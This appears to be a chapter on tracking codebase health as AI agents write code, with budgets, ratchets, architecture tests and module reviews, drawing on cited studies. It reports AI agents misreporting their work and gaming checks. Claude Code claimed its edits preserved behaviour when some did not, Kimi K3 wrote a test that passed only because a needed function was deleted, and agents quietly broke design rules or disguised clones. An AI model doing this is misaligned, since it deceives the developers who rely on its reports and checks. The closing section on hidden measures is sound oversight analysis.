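
Code in poor condition costs money mainly because people spend time understanding and changing it. If an agent can rewrite a module in an hour, the module's condition may no longer matter much. AI could make the repeated rewriting that Cunningham's team relied on practical for any team. A team could let its code deteriorate for a year and then have a better model clean it up.

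He and colleagues raise part of this objection against their own findings. They say future tools may solve the quality problems they measured, since their data end in mid-2025 and the technology has been changing fast. They also question whether complexity scores designed for human-written code penalise the right things in AI-written code. A function with many branches may be tiring for a person to read but easy for a machine to check.

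There is some evidence that models can clean up unhealthy code. In the refactoring experiment by Borg and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the CodeHealth score of 69% of the unhealthy programs without breaking them, compared with 44% for the best medium-sized model. Some of the newest models on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard also write much less redundant code than earlier ones.

But the safest tool in that experiment did the least cleaning:

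| Across all 1,000 programs | Still worked | Worked and had a better CodeHealth score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given one program at a time | 85% | 60% |
| Claude Code, with the same model | 96% | 22% |

Claude Code mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, which makes code easier to read but does not change its structure. It also reported that its edits had not changed how the programs worked, when some had. The researchers had prevented it from running commands, so a normal agent that can run the tests would probably do better.

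Even a low failure rate adds up in a large cleanup. If each file had a 4.5% chance of breaking, roughly Claude Code's overall rate, a cleanup of 50 files would leave all of them working only one time in ten. Tests would catch many of the failures, but RecipeFinder's tests covered about 70% of its lines and were less thorough than those that come with competition programs.

A rewrite also needs someone who knows what the system is supposed to do. An agent that rewrote the shop's support page from its code and tests couldn't discover the unwritten rule that only staff may see who bought a card. Developers who knew the rule could tell the agent, but only if they still remembered it and understood where it applied.

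*Echoes of AI* calls the loss of such knowledge "cognitive debt", a term it takes from Kosmyna and colleagues, who measured the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had lower activity than the others and remembered less about what they had written. Unlike technical debt, which is a problem in the code, cognitive debt affects the people responsible for it. *Echoes of AI* warns that software teams could end up with only a shallow understanding of codebases that machines increasingly write.

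This would make rewriting less effective as a remedy, even when it takes little effort. A rewrite can remove duplicate functions and tangled branches, but it also makes the team's knowledge of the old structure out of date. If nobody studies the new version, the team understands its system less well after the cleanup than before, as with the ageing programs Parnas described.

There is still little evidence of cognitive debt in software. Writing an essay differs from maintaining a program with colleagues over several years, and Borg and his co-authors didn't measure understanding in their own trial. However, eight of their participants said that AI helped them learn an unfamiliar system, and several of those eight had little experience with Java. A tool that can explain any function on request may reduce some of the cognitive debt it creates, if developers ask for the explanation and check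 that it is right.

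## Monitoring the whole codebase as small changes arrive

To tell whether its codebase is getting better or worse, a team has to measure the same property of the whole codebase repeatedly and compare the results. A tool that explains any function on request can't show this trend. These measurements supplement per-change checks. A bad result usually leads to a repair, rather than blocking a single change as a failed test does.

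### From a measurement to a repair

Suppose the gift-card shop now has 200,000 lines of code, accepts 40 changes a week and wants to control duplication. The work has six steps:

1. Choose a property. The team picks the share of lines that belong to a clone of at least five lines, because its developers have twice corrected one copy of a rule and missed another.
2. Measure the whole codebase on a schedule. Every Sunday night, a server runs the same clone detector with the same settings on the latest accepted version. The first result is 4.0%, or 8,000 lines.
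3. Keep the series. The team stores each result with its date, the version of the code and the version of the detector.
4. Set a limit. The team decides which value, or which rise, calls for action.
5. Trace a breach to its causes. A developer lists the clones that exist now but didn't exist at the last good reading, and finds the changes that added them.
6. Assign the repair. A named person gets time to remove the worst clones, and next Sunday's reading shows whether it worked.

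If a team stores the number of duplicated lines and the total number of lines as well as the percentage, it can see whether a fall in the percentage came from removing clones or from adding other code.

Version control keeps old versions of the code, so a team can measure one version from each of the past 36 months in an afternoon instead of waiting a year for a useful series. If the team replaces the detector, it can remeasure those versions with the new one so that old and new figures stay comparable, unlike some of those in GitClear's reports.

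If duplication exceeds its limit because it jumped at some point in the last 400 changes, a developer can find the jump by repeatedly halving the range. Each step measures the middle version to see which half contains the jump, and the search takes about nine measurements. If duplication rose gradually, the developer has to add up what each change contributed. Both methods take only computing time, because a clone detector gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. Noisy properties such as speed need many measurements or a method like change-point detection.

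### A budget, a ratchet and a trend alarm

Suppose duplication at the shop rises by 0.05 percentage points a week. If the codebase stays about the same size, that is 100 more duplicated lines a week. Few reviewers would object to the average of two and a half lines per change.

The team could set its limit in three ways. A budget is a fixed ceiling, here 4.5%. A ratchet starts at the current value, here 4.0%, tightens whenever the measured value improves, and never loosens. A trend alarm goes off when duplication rises too quickly, here by an average of more than 0.03 points a week over the last four weeks.

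If nobody acts, the readings look like this:

| End of week | Changes accepted | Duplication | Budget (4.5%) | Ratchet (4.0%) | Trend alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.05% | Within | Exceeded | Not enough data |
| 4 | 160 | 4.20% | Within | Exceeded | On |
| 10 | 400 | 4.50% | At the ceiling | Exceeded | On |
| 11 | 440 | 4.55% | Exceeded | Exceeded | On |

The budget lets the team make trade-offs, such as copying some payment code to get the shop ready for December and tidying up in January. But the team gets no warning for ten weeks and then has 1,000 extra duplicated lines to deal with, some of which newer code already depends on. A budget also doesn't preserve improvements. If somebody brings duplication down to 3.7%, it can rise at the same rate for 16 weeks before reaching the ceiling.

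With a ratchet, the team has to act in the first week, while there are only 100 lines to fix and the people who wrote them still remember them. A ratchet also keeps any improvement because its limit can only tighten, unlike the moving baselines that let a start-up time grow from 400 to 980 ms.

Ratchets cause trouble when the measured value can improve for the wrong reason. Suppose the shop adds a feature with 5,000 lines of code, none of them duplicated. The duplicated share falls from 4.0% to 3.9% (8,000 ÷ 205,000), and the ratchet lowers the limit to match. If the shop later drops the feature and deletes its code, the share returns to 4.0% and exceeds the limit, although nobody has copied a line. The team could apply the ratchet to the number of duplicated lines instead, but then the limit would not rise even if the codebase doubled in size.

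Noise is a worse problem, because a ratchet sets its limit at the best reading so far, even if that reading was luck. Suppose the shop's start-up time stays at 400 ms but single readings have a standard deviation of 8 ms. The best of 20 weekly readings will typically be about 385 ms. If that became the limit, about 97% of later readings would fail even if nobody changed the code. Ratchets therefore work best for exact counts that should be zero, such as dependency cycles.

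The trend alarm went off after 160 changes, six weeks before duplication reached the ceiling. Unlike a ratchet, it allows a single bad week. But duplication could rise by 0.02 points a week without ever setting it off, and would still reach 4.5% after 25 weeks. The shop would do well to use the alarm as a warning, keep the budget as a backstop, and use ratchets for cycles and forbidden links.

### The change that trips the limit

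Change 401 corrects an error in refunds and adds four duplicated lines. It is also the change that takes duplication over 4.5%. Suppose the rise came about like this:

| Changes | Duplicated lines added by each | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|
| 330 of the first 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 of the first 400 | 10 | 59.8% |
| 10 of the first 400 | 40 | 39.8% |
| Change 401 | 4 | 0.4% |

If the budget is checked on each change, the shop accepts the ten changes that added 40 lines each and rejects the refund correction. The correction's author can remove somebody else's clones, ask for an exemption or wait while customers get the wrong refunds. An agent that has to make the check pass might also reword the four lines until the detector no longer matches them, leaving a clone that a search can't find.

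Opening a repair task after a breach is fairer than blocking the change that happened to come last. Removing the clones from the ten largest contributors would bring duplication back to 4.3%. But teams postpone tasks that have no deadline, whereas they can't ignore a blocked merge. As a compromise, while duplication is above 4.5%, the shop could accept only urgent fixes with a written reason and changes that add no clones.

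Blame for a problem can't always be divided fairly among the changes that caused it. When three changes together exposed the names and email addresses of gift-card buyers, undoing any one of them would have closed the leak, so each could be blamed for all of it. Meta's engineers had the same difficulty with slowdowns that came from many changes, none of which was the main source. The repair should therefore go to whoever knows the code well enough to do it, regardless of who caused the problem.

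### Architecture rules that run as tests

Some codebase-wide properties can be tested as pass or fail, so the team doesn't need to watch a trend. The software architects Neal Ford, Rebecca Parsons and Patrick Kua use the term "fitness function" for an automated check that protects an architectural quality as a system changes. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) compares such checks to unit tests and names two tools for writing them, ArchUnit and jQAssistant. Developers write the structural rules as code, and a server runs them along with the other tests.

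Three rules would cover the shop's layers:

```
files in pages/   must not import from storage/
files in rules/   must not import from pages/
files in storage/ must not import from rules/ or pages/
```

The test reads every file, lists what it imports and fails if any import breaks a rule. All four shortcuts that tangled the shop's layers would have failed it. The test covers the whole codebase each time, so the induction argument applies and no accepted version can contain a forbidden import.

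An older codebase might already have 60 forbidden links. Its team can list those 60 as exceptions and make the test fail on any other forbidden link. The team can then delete each exception once somebody has fixed the link, so that the test also fails if that link returns.

Imports show only part of a design. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six AI models build a small task-management program in 90 trials. One rule required the program's services to exchange messages through a shared channel instead of calling each other directly. This made it awkward to notify a task's assignee about a new comment, because the comment service didn't have the assignee's name and wasn't allowed to call the task service for it. In the best solutions, the part that receives requests passed the name along, but some agents quietly broke the rule.

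Canedo checked the results with a program that analysed imports and with an AI judge that scored the code. The two methods' findings on rule-following were only weakly correlated (0.21), and each method found violations that the other missed. A team that relies only on import rules or only on an AI reviewer will therefore miss some violations of its design.

Rules that agents can run seem to help more than rules in prose. Canedo cites *CodeSpec*, a study in which the pass rate on complex tasks was 71.8% with executable specifications and 43.8% with written ones. But *Constraint Decay*, which he also cites, found that adding architectural constraints to a fixed specification lowered agents' performance by an average of 30 percentage points. Each rule should therefore protect something the team would otherwise have to repair.

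OpenAI relied heavily on such rules in a product for which its agent Codex wrote all the code. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, writes that the team divided each business area into six layers and allowed dependencies in only one direction. The team also limited file size and wrote error messages as repair instructions, because an agent would read them. Lopopolo remarks that teams usually postpone this much structure until they have hundreds of engineers. Codex also wrote the checks. When an agent writes the checks on its own code, it makes sense to require a person's approval for any change to a rule or its list of exceptions.

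### 802 developers and a flat merge rate

Teams have traditionally relied on human reviewers for everything that no rule covers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the Cursor study, examines what happened to review at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

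| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. Not all of the rise is due to AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of the gain was a factor of 1.46.

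Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. Reviewers kept up mostly by approving more changes without a comment, and the company sent more reviews to AI. If the percentages and the growth in volume start from the same baseline, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11).

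He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

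A flat merge rate is weak evidence that code quality has held steady, because reviewers may be reading less closely and approving changes they would once have sent back. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change that caused it. The second price function, show_amount, would count as one merge and no reverts. Meanwhile, the company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines, and the study has no measurements of the code's duplication, complexity or structure.

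This company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so it may be an extreme case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference across 224 organisations with AI projects. The median gap in review rates between AI pull requests and others was 8.1 percentage points, with AI pull requests reviewed less often. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how teams treat AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review.

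Hiring enough reviewers to read everything closely would use up much of what the company gained. He and colleagues suggest that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and monitor which code people no longer review. The amount of code that nobody has read is a property of the whole codebase, and a company could track it over time like any other.

### Reading whole modules

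People can also review the codebase in a different unit. Each week, the shop could pick two of its modules at random and have two developers read each one from start to finish, as it stands today. They would look for things that tools can't measure:

- whether they can explain what the module does and why it has this structure
- whether it repeats work that another module already does in different words
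- whether it depends on a rule that nobody has written down
- whether it checks access in the same way as the rest of the shop

Someone reading the support page's code would see that any logged-in customer can open the page and that it shows the buyer's name and email address. Three reviewers approved the changes that caused this leak, but none of them saw both facts in the edited lines. A reader who finds an unwritten rule can also turn it into a test, so whoever does the next review can focus on something else.

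Suppose the shop has 60 modules. In ten weeks, the developers would read 20 of them. If six of the 60 share the same problem, the chance of finding at least one of those six is about 92%. If only one module has it, the chance is one in three. Sampling is good at finding problems that have spread through a codebase but poor at finding a single dangerous fault. Modules that handle money or personal data need a review on a fixed schedule in addition to sampling.

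Random choice matters because developers would otherwise pick the modules they already worry about. Reviewing those may be useful, but it can't show the state of the whole codebase. If readers can't explain five of 20 randomly chosen modules, a reasonable estimate is that they couldn't explain 25% of all modules, though the true figure could be roughly 10% to 50%. The series becomes more informative as reviews accumulate.

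The case for reading whole modules rests mostly on this reasoning, not on trials. The reading takes time from experienced developers, who already have more to review. At half a day per reader, two modules a week would take the shop two working days. But it is one of the few measures that also slows cognitive debt, the loss of understanding of the code, because people have to study the code to do it.

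### Instructions committed to the codebase

Preventing poor code should take less work than finding it later. Many teams now keep instruction files for AI tools in the codebase, with coding standards and rules such as "use the shared price function". In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether projects with such files fare better. They reanalysed the open-source projects from the earlier study of coding agents, dividing them by whether the codebase contained any AI configuration in November 2025. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting agents in projects where they were the first AI tool.

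| Measure | No committed configuration | Committed configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Duplicate lines as a share of all lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

Projects with instructions added more code than projects without them, but their complexity rose only half as much. The data don't show that the instructions caused this difference. If they did, writing a few pages of text would be an easy way to limit the growth in complexity.

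The main problem is timing, because only 3.8% of the projects with configuration had committed any of it before the month they adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that some teams may have written instructions because quality was already slipping, in which case the true benefit would be larger than it looks. But careful teams may also be more likely to write instructions, and they would probably have had less trouble anyway. The projects with configuration were also more popular, with a median of 174 GitHub stars compared with 55 for those without, and may have used stronger models.

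The gap could also be partly chance. The effect on complexity is statistically significant in each group, but the difference between the groups has a p-value of about 0.18, calculated from the published standard errors and assuming the groups are independent. The researchers call their findings hypothesis-generating.

Even if the instructions do work, complexity still rose by 27% in the projects that had them. In SlopCodeBench's prompt experiment, the code started cleaner but still eroded in most runs. Instructions also go out of date. In a separate sample of company codebases, developers had never modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files after committing them. OpenAI's team first tried one large instruction file, which Lopopolo says quickly filled with stale rules. The team then switched to a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents, and automated checks verify that those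 documents are up to date.

### Scheduled clean-up by agents

OpenAI's team had to repair bad code as well as prevent it. Over five months, Codex produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests. It copied whatever patterns it found in the codebase, including poor ones. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning the code, but they couldn't keep up.

They then wrote down a set of "golden principles", such as using shared packages instead of writing new helper functions. Codex now regularly searches the codebase for departures from these principles, updates a quality grade for each area and opens small refactoring pull requests. Lopopolo says most of these pull requests can be reviewed in under a minute and are then merged automatically.

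This routine covers most of the six steps, since it examines the whole codebase on a schedule, keeps grades over time and assigns repairs. It is unclear how well it works, because OpenAI sells Codex, Lopopolo gives no measurements from before and after the clean-ups began, and the grades are part of the process that Codex itself maintains. He also says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the architecture will remain over years. A one-minute review of a clean-up is itself a per-change check, so the team still needs an independent measure of whether thousands of clean-ups improve the whole codebase.

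Research on other projects suggests that agents' refactoring is often modest. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, analysed 3,907 commits in open-source Java projects in which agents had set out to refactor. The median change in the number of code smells was zero, though the average fell because a few commits removed many. Changes that restructured code inside classes shortened the affected class by a median of about 15 lines. But splitting a class also creates a new one, and the researchers didn't measure whether the whole project became simpler.

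Agents also rarely refactored to remove duplication, the reason that matters most to the gift-card shop. It was the main purpose of 1.1% of their refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% in an earlier survey of human developers. The two figures come from different kinds of data, but the gap is large. A team that wants fewer clones should probably ask agents to remove duplication rather than ask for "cleaner code".

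In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find and remove obsolete code. They restored code that developers had deleted from 34 popular Python projects, an average of 257 lines across 16 files. The restored code conflicted with the current code and made tests fail. Agents had to remove it and get the software working again, without access to the tests used to grade their work.

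The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, fully solved 23% of the 200 tasks, although it deleted 76% of the obsolete lines on average. Most failures were incomplete repairs. In about 8% of all runs, the agent broke something that had worked before. In one of these runs, Kimi K3 deleted a function that the software still needed, then wrote a test that passed because it checked only that the function was gone.

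Yuan and colleagues also gave three models the same broken projects without mentioning clean-up, and the share of obsolete lines the models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. An agent fixing a fault will therefore leave behind much of the old code it would remove if asked, which is a good reason to schedule clean-up as separate work.

The benchmark is harder than ordinary maintenance in some ways, because a real clean-up agent can run the project's tests and old code rarely returns to 16 files at once. But obsolete code in a real project often breaks no test, so the agent has fewer clues about where it is. The 23% figure suggests that a team shouldn't let large clean-ups merge after a minute's review, but it doesn't estimate how often OpenAI's small ones succeed.

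### Keeping some measures out of the agent's sight

Agents refactor more thoroughly when they have access to a quality score. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 competition programs twice, once without and once with a tool that reported the program's CodeHealth score and a list of code smells. The agent could query the tool again after making changes. With the tool, it restructured more code and made fewer cosmetic edits, and the share of successful refactorings rose by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the language.

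A refactoring counted as successful if the program still passed its tests and its CodeHealth score went up, so the agent was judged by the same score it was trying to raise. Its changes also introduced new smells related to coupling, meaning that parts of the program depended more on each other. One would expect this if an agent improved the measured property partly at the expense of others. The researchers, who include CodeScene's Borg, state this limit and don't claim to have shown better maintainability in general.

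The agent succeeded less often with the tool than without it on the worst code, the programs with low initial scores. With the tool, it made larger changes, which more often broke these programs. The score below which the tool lowered the success rate ranged from 4.9 for C++ to 7.1 for Python. The agent was a small open model that couldn't run the tests, so stronger agents may well do better.

The broader objection to monitoring, that any measure stops being useful once people or agents aim for it, is partly right. An agent under a limit on function length can split a function every 25 lines, and one under a limit on clones can disguise the copies. But people don't always game a visible target. Developers at the company that set out to double its merged pull requests could have split their work into smaller pieces. Instead, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

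A team can make it harder for agents to game its measures by hiding some of them. At the shop, agents could see the duplication figure and the architecture rules, because they need that feedback to make repairs. The team could hide a coupling measure and a second clone detector that compares what functions do. If the visible duplication figure falls while the hidden detector finds more repeated functions, agents are probably disguising clones. The team can't use hidden measures to block changes, because an agent that fails a check learns that the check exists.

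Even a hidden measure is only a stand-in for what the team cares about, which is whether the next change will be easy and safe. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a preregistered study of 465 agent-written pull requests, reports that the CodeHealth score predicts how much text AI reviewers have to process, which teams pay for. This supports the score, but the amount of text a reviewer processes isn't the same as the difficulty of the next change.

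The shop could measure that difficulty with a few standard tasks, such as adding a payment method or changing how prices look. Every quarter, an agent would attempt them on the current version and on the version from a year ago, and the team would throw away the code it writes. Using the same model on both versions prevents progress in AI from hiding a decline in the code. Agents' results vary, so each task needs several attempts, and the team should judge each attempt with tests that the agent can't see.

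Suppose the agent needs 30 minutes on last year's version and 45 on today's. Some of the extra time may come from features the shop wanted, since a larger codebase takes longer to search. But if CodeHealth rose over the same year, the team would know the score had missed something and could read the modules where the agent lost the most time.
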